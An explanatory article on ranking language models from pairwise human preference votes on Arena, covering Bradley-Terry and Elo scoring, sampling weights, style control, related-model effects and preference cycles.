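# Ranking language models from human preference votes: Bradley-Terry scores, Rank Centrality, ties and statistical uncertainty

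## From votes on pairs of answers to a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks language models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. The best known is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts millions of these votes into one score per model and sorts the models by score. Its main text board covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Similar boards exist for images, video and web development, and Arena reported more than 82 million votes across the whole platform in June 2026.

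A reader who sees Carbon ranked above Argon will probably conclude that people prefer Carbon's answers. The votes may or may not support that conclusion, depending on how Arena collects them, what it computes from them, and what "prefer" means.

### One vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, argues that asking people to compare answers is more practical than asking them to grade each one. It is hard to get a large crowd to use the same grading scale, and people can compare two answers without one.

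To vote, a visitor to Arena first writes a prompt. Arena then draws two models, sends the prompt to both and displays their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote at once or send follow-up prompts to the same pair first, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next prompt. Votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

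Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), publicly available models usually have equal chances of being drawn for a comparison, but Arena can raise the chances of new models and of those near the top of the ranking. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

A voter can cast several votes in one session as the conversation continues. For a data release covering April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) reported that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and that one session had 118 votes. In later rounds, both new models receive the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a double rejection, each new model receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. A voter may therefore be judging how well a model continues a conversation that another model began.

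Some newer votes come from people who did not set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that began in March 2026 and turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena has counted these votes since 12 May. It discards the battles that people skip, so every vote it keeps from the experiment is a win for one side.

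Each vote is recorded as one row of data. In the 2025 release, the row contains the conversation, the names of the two models, the outcome and some labels, such as whether the prompt involves code. The basic ranking calculation doesn't need the conversation or the labels. The worked example for *arena rank*, LMArena's open-source package for computing the scores, loads only three columns: first model, second model and winner.

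The data also contain no verdicts on pairs that Arena did not draw. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 53 models in *Arena 140K*, its catalogue entry for the same release, and notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs. These models form 1,378 possible pairs, so a typical prompt produces a verdict on only one of them. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) treat this as a missing-data problem in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They write X for the prompt and Y<sub>jk</sub> for the verdict that a person would give on models j and k. Y<sub>jk</sub> is visible only when S<sub>jk</sub> equals 1, which means that someone compared the pair.

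They make two assumptions to learn about the missing verdicts from the visible ones. The first is that every pair has some chance of coming up on every kind of prompt. The second is that, once the prompt is known, the choice of pair is unrelated to how the vote would have gone.

### Win probabilities and the best of three models

Every ranking method is based on the win probability, the chance that a person drawn from the population prefers model j's answer to model k's. It can be for a single prompt or an average over all prompts. If a model has a win probability of 80% against a rival on coding prompts and 40% on poems, its overall win probability depends on how many people ask for each.

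Ranking formulas often use log-odds instead of probabilities. A win probability of 70% means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 2.33, about 0.85. An even match has log-odds of 0, and the two models in a pair have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), converts log-odds back into a probability, so 1 becomes 73%, 2 becomes 88% and 3 becomes 95%. Log-odds can take any value, so adding or subtracting them gives a number that still converts to a valid probability. This makes them convenient for the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption about log-odds that Arena's scores are based on.

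Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and we know their true win probabilities exactly. We leave ties for later, so every vote here is a win for one of the two models compared.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% |
| C | 30% | 10% | – | 20% |

Which model is best depends on the measure. A wins both of its match-ups, so most people prefer its answers to B's. But B has the higher average win rate (its Borda score, in voting theory) because it beats C so heavily. Collecting more votes would not resolve this difference, because the table has no sampling error.

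They disagree because they measure different things. A company that has narrowed its choice to A and B should care about the 55%. Someone who wants the model most likely to please when the alternative is a random competitor should care about the average. Awkwardly, though, the average depends on which other models are on the board. Removing C lowers B's average from 67.5% to 45%, even though neither B nor anyone's taste has changed.

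How often each pair meets also matters. If A and B each fought more than two-thirds of their battles against the other, A would have the higher raw win rate as well. To deal with this, Chiang and colleagues weight the votes as if every pair were equally likely to meet, which is reasonable but still a convention.

So we have to define "best" before we can estimate it. The ranking target, which statisticians call the estimand, is the population quantity that a leaderboard score should estimate. One possible target is a model's average win rate against the other models. Another is the number of rivals it beats more often than not. In the example, these two targets put different models first.

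### Estimates and intervals

The population and the definition fix a target, which nobody observes directly. Arena publishes an estimate of it, computed from the votes it has. Another week's voters would have produced slightly different estimates of the same target. Chiang and colleagues distinguish the target from the estimate, defining a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with higher true scores. The published rank comes from estimated scores, so it can be wrong even when the method is sound.

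Suppose that 100 people vote only on A and B. On average 55 of them choose A, but the count varies from sample to sample. In about 13% of samples, B gets more votes and would wrongly be ranked above A.

A confidence interval gives a range around the estimate. If A wins 55 of the 100 votes, the usual 95% interval for its win probability runs from about 45% to 65%, so people may in fact prefer B. With 2,000 votes and the same share for A, the interval narrows to about 53% to 57%, which is entirely above 50%, so we can conclude that people prefer A.

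The "95%" describes the procedure rather than the particular range. If we collected the votes afresh many times and computed an interval each time, the share of intervals containing the true value would be the coverage, which is 95% for a valid 95% interval. Coverage can fail in two ways. The interval may be too narrow because the votes carry less information than the formula assumes, or it may have a reasonable width but be centered on the wrong number because the method estimates something other than the target. More votes make the second failure worse, since the interval shrinks while the error stays the same.

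### From a rank to a preference

For each model the board lists a rank, a score with a plus-or-minus figure, a vote count, and a "rank spread", which is the range of ranks compatible with the uncertainty in the scores. Arena (2026), in its guide to these columns, tells readers that the rankings "reflect how models perform in practical use cases". Written out, the step from "A ranks above B" to "people prefer A to B" is an argument with four premises:

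1. A vote records a real preference between the two answers.
2. The votes that Arena counts represent a stated population of prompts and people.
3. One number per model summarises the win probabilities adequately.
4. The reported uncertainty is correct.

If all four hold, and A's lead is larger than the uncertainty can explain, then people in that population prefer A to B. None of the four is true by definition, and the following sections test them.

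There is decent evidence that votes record preferences. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and Arena removes votes from users whose patterns look arbitrary. But other factors also affect votes. In the battles that interrupt ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. Correcting for position is easy to justify, but the case for correcting the company effect is less clear, since a person might really prefer an answer that fits what came before. Subtracting that effect means deciding that this kind of preference should not count.

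The population is harder to define. Arena describes its voters as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but they are whoever turns up rather than a sample from a defined group. The mix of conversations also changes over time. English made up 77% of conversations in the data that Chiang and colleagues described in January 2024, but only slightly more than half in LMArena's data from mid-2025. The votes that Arena began to count in May 2026 lean towards coding and longer, harder prompts. If model A is better at code and model B at everything else, a shift like that can reverse their order even if neither model changes.

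The text board's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the ranking gives each model only one score. Some pairs have probably never been compared directly. The board still lists LLaMA 13B, a model from 2023, but Arena retires old models from battles, so LLaMA 13B has very likely never been compared with Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, their relative position comes entirely from votes on other pairs. Hardly anyone would dispute the order of these two, but the same indirect reasoning also ranks models that are close together, and it can go wrong, particularly for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports simulations, based on Arena's 2024 votes, that infer a new model's win rate against a related older one from votes against unrelated models. The typical error fell from 5.8 percentage points with 100 votes to 2.7 with 3,000, but a systematic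 error of about 2.5 points remained at every number of votes tried.

Arena's size can mislead readers about the uncertainty in its scores. Its nine million votes, spread evenly over 90,951 pairs, come to about 100 per pair, the same number that put B ahead of A in 13% of samples. Arena's intervals are much tighter than 100 votes would justify because the calculation also uses votes on other pairs to estimate each score. This is legitimate to the extent that one number per model describes the win probabilities. The intervals' accuracy also depends on whether the votes are independent of one another, as Frauen and colleagues assume for the records in their analysis. Thirty votes from one person in one long conversation probably carry less information than thirty votes from strangers, and an interval that ignores the difference will be too narrow.

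## The Bradley-Terry model and how Arena fits it

Arena can use votes on all pairs to estimate each score because it assumes that win probabilities follow a simple pattern, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each language model j has one score, β<sub>j</sub>, and the log-odds that people prefer j's answer to k's equal the difference between the two scores:

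P(j beats k) = σ(β<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>k</sub>), where σ is the logistic function

Under Bradley-Terry, the win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores. A model with a score of 1.5 beats a model with a score of 0.5 in 73% of votes, and a model at 8 beats a model at 7 equally often. Other facts about the pair, such as whether one model is a newer version of the other, have no effect on the prediction.

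### The product rule

Take any three models. A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C:

β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>C</sub> = (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>) + (β<sub>B</sub> − β<sub>C</sub>)

Log-odds therefore add along a chain of models, so odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This rule lets Arena compare two models that have never been compared directly. It also means that the 90,951 win probabilities among 427 models depend on only 426 score differences.

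The three models from the previous section break the rule. A beats B 55% of the time, which is odds of 1.22 to 1, and B beats C 90% of the time, which is 9 to 1. The product is 11 to 1, so A should beat C in 92% of votes. The true figure is 70%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three win probabilities. (The next section looks at how far real votes depart from the rule.)

### Fitting the scores

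The usual way to choose the scores is maximum likelihood: find the scores under which the observed votes would have been most probable. Leaving ties aside, let w<sub>jk</sub> be the number of votes that j won against k. The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum over all pairs:

log L(β) = Σ<sub>j&lt;k</sub> [ w<sub>jk</sub> log σ(β<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>k</sub>) + w<sub>kj</sub> log σ(β<sub>k</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>) ]

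With two models and 55 wins for A in 100 votes, log L is highest at a score difference of 0.20, where the fitted win probability is exactly 55%. With more models, the fit usually can't match every pair's observed win rate, but it does match each model's total wins. At the maximum, the slope of log L with respect to each model's score is zero, which means that the model's fitted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins.

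The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore a convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero, and others make the scores sum to zero. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *am-ELO*, citing a result from 1929, that log L has at most one maximum once one score is fixed.

There may still be no unique answer if the votes don't link all the models. Suppose people have compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D. Then we can add any amount to the scores of both A and B without changing the likelihood, so we can't tell from the votes whether A is better than C. To avoid this, every pair of models has to be linked by a chain of comparisons. A leaderboard can place a 2023 model relative to a 2026 one because people compared each generation with the next before Arena retired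 the older one.

Even when the votes connect all the models, some scores can be infinite. A model that has won every vote fits best with an infinitely high score, and the same problem arises if every model in one group has won every vote against models outside it. Arena's post on extensions of its method describes the standard remedy, adding a small penalty for large scores.

### Points

Arena reports scores on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, in which 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. One unit of log-odds is thus about 174 points, and a model's win probability depends on its lead in points:

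| Lead | Odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 35 points | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The first row shows the lead of Gemini 4 Carbon, the top-ranked model on the November 2026 board, over the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon. Even if every assumption holds and the scores are exact, Carbon's answer loses to Argon's in 49 of 100 decisive votes.

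Arena also adds 1,000 points to bring the scores into the range familiar from chess, a step it calls purely cosmetic. But the constant matters when readers compare scores from separate fits. In LMArena's worked example, which uses only the votes released in mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124. That score can't be compared with Carbon's 1,527, because the two fits cover different models and may not have the same zero point. Comparisons over time have the same problem. According to Arena, the average score of the five leading text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in April 2026. This is a gain of almost 500 points only if the fits share the same zero point, which the votes don't determine.

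### Elo updating

People often call Arena's scores Elo scores, and until December 2023 they were. Chiang and colleagues announced the change to Bradley-Terry that month. Elo uses the same formula for the win probability but a different way of computing the scores. It goes through the votes one at a time, and after each vote it moves both models' scores according to how surprising the result was:

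new score = old score + K × (result − predicted win probability)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, with K equal to 32. If A wins the first vote, A moves to 1,016 and B to 984. If B then wins the second, a mild upset, the scores become about 998.5 for A and 1,001.5 for B. If the two votes come in the opposite order, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the models equal scores in both cases, as expected after one win each.

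Liu and colleagues show that the Elo update is a single gradient ascent step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, computed from one vote. Each vote is used only once, and the ratings rarely settle at the maximum. They keep moving with the latest results, and a larger K gives those results more weight.

This property is useful for chess because players improve and decline. It also lets federations update ratings after each game without collecting every result in one place. Arena said language models are different because it has the complete record of votes and most models don't change after release. But a company can alter a model behind its public interface without notice, so Arena tries to pin down specific versions.

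Arena had tried to find a K that kept scores stable and still let new models climb quickly. It ended up shuffling the votes 1,000 times and running Elo on each shuffle. This gave stable scores, but the resulting intervals were too wide. The later Bradley-Terry scores were very close to the Elo scores averaged over the shuffles, and the rankings were nearly identical, so the switch mainly improved the intervals. Anyone who runs plain Elo on preference votes still has to choose K, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that the right settings for AI models aren't obvious.

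### What the fit estimates when the model is false

Maximum likelihood returns scores whether or not the product rule holds. Chiang and colleagues therefore define a ranking target that doesn't require the rule to hold. It is the set of scores that minimises the expected cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the scores assign to the vote that was cast. With unlimited votes, the maximum-likelihood scores would converge to this target.

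The average is taken over votes, so pairs with more votes get more weight. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, this weighting doesn't change the target, because one set of scores is best for every pair. If the model is false, the scores are a compromise between pairs, and they depend more on the pairs with more votes.

The table shows how much this can matter in the three-model example. It lists the win probabilities implied by the best-fitting scores under two ways of collecting votes, both with unlimited data.

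| | True value | All pairs equally frequent | B and C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 46% | 55% |
| A beats C | 70% | 79% | 70% |
| B beats C | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Fitted order | – | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Leader's margin | – | 26 points | 35 points |

In the middle column, B leads by 26 points, although most people prefer A's answers to B's. This is because each model's fitted win probabilities must add up to the same total as its true ones, which is 125% for A and 135% for B. When all pairs are compared equally often, a model with a higher total always gets a higher score, so Bradley-Terry and Borda scores rank the models in the same order.

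In the last column, the votes cover only two pairs, and the scores reproduce both exactly. The scores imply that B beats C 66% of the time instead of the true 90%, but the data contain no votes between B and C that would expose the error. The product rule can only be tested when the votes form a closed loop of three or more models, so a perfect fit without such a loop is no evidence for the rule.

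Between these extremes, A and B get equal scores when B and C meet one-third as often as each of the other two pairs. A leads below that frequency and B leads above it. Whoever schedules the battles can therefore decide the winner without changing any votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if the statistical model is false and the fit ignores unequal pair frequencies, different sampling policies can produce different rankings from the same preferences, however many votes there are.

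Arena may have had this problem when it switched from Elo. It separated two versions of GPT-4 it had previously counted as one, and the March 2023 version scored 1,201 against 1,152 for the June version, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win probability. Arena had retired the March version in late June, so that version had no battles against models added from July onwards. Arena listed these missing match-ups as one possible explanation for the gap, along with a change in its voters or their prompts over the summer and a real preference for the older version. It then put the March version back into battles and collected 1,000 new votes, in which the model still did well. This result makes the missing match-ups a less likely explanation. Collecting votes was the right kind of check, because only new votes on the missing pairs can settle the question.

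### Weighting by inverse selection probability

Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others because votes on closely matched models are more useful for separating them, and new models need votes quickly. To keep this uneven sampling from altering the target, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by its pair's selection probability, the chance that Arena drew that pair.

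If Arena draws A and B in 45% of battles, A and C in 45%, and B and C in 10%, a thousand votes would include about 450, 450 and 100 from these pairs. Ignoring sampling error, A leads B by about 8 points without weights. With weights, each vote on the first two pairs counts as 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and each vote on B and C counts as 1/0.10, or 10. Every pair then has a total weight of about 1,000, as if all pairs were equally frequent, and B leads A by 26 points. If Arena changed how often it draws each pair, the weights would change too, but the scores being estimated would stay the same.

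The weights determine the target, which may not be the one a reader wants. In this example, weighting changes the ranking so that it no longer agrees with the head-to-head preference between A and B.

Weighting also makes the scores less precise. The 100 votes on B and C now carry a third of the total weight, so chance variation in them has a large effect on all three scores. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, it reported that the confidence intervals had widened and expected this to produce more ties in the ranking. That scheme weights battles by how often they appear in the data, whereas the 2024 paper used the probabilities with which Arena drew the pairs. Arena wanted to compensate for the fact that new models have had little time to collect votes and retired models can't collect any more. LMArena included the weighting in Arena-Rank, the package it released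 in December 2025 and described as the code behind all its leaderboards.

Two models that were never compared have no votes to weight. Chiang and colleagues' theory requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection, and a leaderboard that retires models can't meet this requirement for pairs from different years. At best, the weights equalise the pairs that were compared. They don't equalise prompts, since all the votes between two models retired in 2023 come from that year's users and questions.

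### Style control

The scores are the coefficients of a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, so it is easy to add other explanations for a vote. Arena names this as one of its reasons for using Bradley-Terry. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, added the style of the answers:

log-odds(left beats right) = β<sub>left</sub> − β<sub>right</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>Z<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sub>4</sub>Z<sub>4</sub>

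The four Z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* defines each term as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, which it then normalises. The same gap therefore counts for more when the answers are short. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

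The regression estimates the γ coefficients together with the models' scores. It can separate them because the same pair of models is compared on many prompts, and which answer is longer varies from prompt to prompt. If the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, the regression attributes those wins to length.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual when normalising, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the win probability in an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. Controlling for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th overall, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.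 ChatGPT-4o stayed first in both rankings.

A style-controlled score estimates which model people would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS wanted to separate the effect of content from that of style because a model can win votes with long, attractively formatted answers that are no more correct than a rival's short ones.

One objection to controlling for style is that length and formatting may be part of what makes an answer good. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an explanation can be longer because it covers more. LMSYS accepts much of this objection and gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model writes out its steps, making the answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression has a term for length but none for correctness, so it can attribute to length some votes that the model won by being correct, and so lower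 the model's score. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

Its results show how the coefficient for one feature can include the effect of another. When the regression controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Much of the apparent preference for lists reflected something else, and some of the apparent preference for length could likewise reflect an unmeasured feature such as accuracy.

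LMSYS also writes that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". That seems right, so the choice between the scores depends on what the reader wants to know. Only the uncontrolled score directly measures the preferences that voters expressed. It is the better choice for someone who will use the models as they come, because their users will see the long answers and the lists. The controlled score is more useful to someone who can ask for a particular length and format, or who thinks that voters in a hurry reward polish too much.

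Other controls raise the same issue to different degrees. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone and emojis, and acknowledged that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is the easiest of these to justify because it isn't a property of the text, although users do have to wait longer for a slow model.

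### Two terms for votes inside ordinary chats

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards to correct for position and company effects in battles that interrupt ordinary chats.

The first term marks a vote as coming from such a battle. Its coefficient is a fixed bonus for whichever model is on the left. If each model appears on the left about half the time, leaving out this bonus would have little effect on the ranking, because the bonus helps each model about as often as it hurts it. The scores would only move slightly closer together.

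The second term marks battles in which a model comes from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena draws the two competitors at random, but the visitor may have chosen the earlier model, so this advantage doesn't cancel out. A company whose models are popular in ordinary chats would get it more often than its rivals, and without the correction its models' scores would be inflated.

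### Which version is on the screen

The style and chat terms both assume that an effect has the same size for all models and prompts on a board, but effects can differ between boards. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affects votes on answers with web search differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made plain Bradley-Terry the default for Search Arena while it studied the difference. Its changelog records no reversal up to 26 October 2026, although the default now includes the two chat terms introduced in May 2026. Arena also publishes a style-controlled version of the Search board, as it does for text, vision and documents.

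Since July 2026, the text and search boards have offered an optional ranking that reflects factual accuracy as well as human preference. Arena labels factual claims in the answers and fits a composite Bradley-Terry model to the human votes and the factuality labels together, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. Under this option, a model that people like but that often gets facts wrong can't reach the top. Readers have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

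## When one score per model is not enough

When the product rule holds, the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of models. In the three-model example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A are 0.20, 2.20 and −0.85, which sum to 1.55. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, some set of scores fits every pair, as Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*.

Xing also examined human votes from Arena and found that the loop sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain. The Bradley-Terry model therefore does not hold exactly for Arena's votes, which is expected with such a simple model and so much data. It is more useful to know where the model is wrong, by how much, and whether its errors change which language model people seem to prefer.

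One score per model can be inadequate for four reasons. People may tell similar models apart more consistently than unrelated ones. Majority preferences may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The better model may also depend on the prompt or on who is voting. Differences between prompts and between voters can cause the first two problems, but they also matter when the scores fit the overall win probabilities perfectly, because an average can hide opposite preferences.

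### Similar models

The problem with similar options was known before language models existed. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed an axiom of choice under which the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Gerard Debreu objected a year later with an example about two recordings of the same music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under Luce's axiom, the car and the red bus remain equally likely, and the blue bus is as likely as the red one, so each option gets a third of the trips. In reality the commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

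Arena shows two answers at a time, so the scores need to predict choices between pairs. Suppose the blue bus is ten cents cheaper than the red one. Hardly any drivers will switch for ten cents, so the two buses do about equally well against the car, and Bradley-Terry would predict a nearly even split between them. But almost everyone choosing between the buses will take the cheaper one, since price is the only difference that matters. Similarly, two versions of a language model may share their style, knowledge and habits, so voters compare them on the few things that changed.

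Soovadeep Bakshi and colleagues tested this prediction in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = k × (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)

For unrelated models, k is 1. When k is larger, votes on a pair are more lopsided than the gap in scores implies. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

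The researchers estimated one k for each kind of relation between models, because a separate k for every pair would let the formula fit almost any win rates and explain nothing. They sorted the pairs by public information about the models' origins before using any votes. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

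| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 | k, 2025 | Shared-opponent slope, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.28 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.23 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated models | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 0.99 |

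For the last column, Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against the same opponents. This check doesn't require fitting scores to all the models at once. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. If the product rule held, the slope of the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds would be 1. The slope is very close to 1 for pairs of unrelated models and well above 1 for pairs of versions of the same model.

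The 2025 column uses about 140,000 newer votes released by LMArena. Its estimates point in the same direction, but they are much weaker evidence because they come from a thirteenth as many votes, and each interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. Together, the three estimates are still evidence against plain Bradley-Terry (p = 0.004, when pairs with at least 30 decisive votes are included).

The size of the effect depends on how one treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, as in Arena's scoring, the 2023–24 multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Related models also tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Timing seems a less likely explanation, even though Arena often matches a new model against its predecessor soon after launch. Giving every model a separate score each week barely changes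 the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other have a k of 0.99.

The text of the answers may help explain this. In the 2025 votes, pairs of models with more similar wording had higher multipliers, and family labels added little predictive information beyond wording. In answers from 2024, similar formatting was a better predictor than similar wording, and family labels still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both years.

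Xing instead attributes the variation in multipliers to voters' limited attention. Voters miss differences that are hard to see, so an even split may mean that one answer is much better but few people noticed. If so, near-copies should have low multipliers, because their differences are the hardest to see. Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite, although inattention could still explain departures from the product rule on other pairs.

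### What the multiplier changes

A multiplier above 1 strengthens a preference without changing its direction, so most people still prefer the model with the higher score. But ignoring the multiplier can distort the scores, and Xing shows that this can reverse the order of two models, as the plain fit did with A and B in the three-model example.

When Bakshi and colleagues corrected Arena's 2023–24 scores, no two related models changed places. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999. The ranking is stable because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models.

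The effect therefore matters mainly to people who want head-to-head odds, such as a lab measuring how much its new version improves on the old one. On votes left out of the fit, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Multipliers for the three relations reduced this error to about 4%.

It isn't clear that the correction helps with new releases. In one test, the researchers learned the multipliers from the 2023–24 votes and used them unchanged to predict the winners of votes between related models in the 2025 release. Cross-entropy improved by 0.00014 per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to +0.0017, and the multipliers tended to overcorrect. Even an ideal correction would be hard to detect this way, because related models are usually closely matched, and making the odds 10% steeper changes their win rates by only about one percentage point.

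A lab can avoid the problem by collecting votes on the pair it cares about. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between two related models were enough to estimate one's win rate against the other with a typical error of 3 percentage points.

### Learning the pattern from votes alone

The family correction relies on knowing which models are related. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, had already tried to learn from the votes themselves which pairs people judge more sharply. They started from a 1927 idea of the psychologist Louis Thurstone: each model's performance varies around its average from one vote to the next, and the voter picks whichever model does better on the occasion. The difference between two models' performances then has variance

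s<sub>AB</sub> = σ<sub>AA</sub> + σ<sub>BB</sub> − 2σ<sub>AB</sub>

where σ<sub>AA</sub> and σ<sub>BB</sub> are the models' own variances and σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance. The log-odds that A wins equal the score gap divided by the square root of s<sub>AB</sub>. If two models tend to do well and badly on the same occasions, their covariance is high, s<sub>AB</sub> is small, and even a modest gap produces lopsided votes. This is the bus argument in algebra. If all models have the same variance and unrelated ones vary independently, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between two versions of one model.

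With 129 language models, there are 8,385 variances and covariances to estimate. Ameli and colleagues reduced this number with a factor model, which gives each language model its own variance and a position on a few hidden factors, then derives the covariances from those positions. They also let the chance of a tie vary between pairs, and reported a much better fit to Arena's data than standard statistical models achieve.

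Hundreds of extra parameters should improve the fit, so a harder test is predicting votes that weren't used to fit the model. Bakshi and colleagues reproduced the covariance model and tested it this way. Plain Bradley-Terry, extended to predict ties, has a cross-entropy of about 1.05 per vote. The covariance model, with four parameters per language model, lowered this by at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs missing from its training data. The family correction has only six extra parameters, and it lowered cross-entropy by nearly 0.001 on a random fifth of the 2023–24 votes, although about 95% of that improvement came from predicting ties better. With the same six parameters added, the covariance model matched the family correction on those votes, which suggests that the useful information was in the family labels.

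Different sets of covariances can give the same s for every pair, and hence the same win probabilities. Votes between two answers, as in Arena's battles, therefore cannot identify the correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this, and also proves that choices of the best of three can identify them.

### Cycles

In a cycle, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any set of scores will get the direction of at least one of these preferences wrong. A cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this old paradox to show that three people with consistent rankings can produce a group preference that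 no score represents.

Win probabilities can violate the product rule without forming a cycle. In the three-model example, the loop sum is 1.55, but A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so the majorities still rank the models A, B, C. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that rules out cycles. It requires that if A wins at least half its votes against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A wins at least half against C. Bradley-Terry implies this condition but is stricter.

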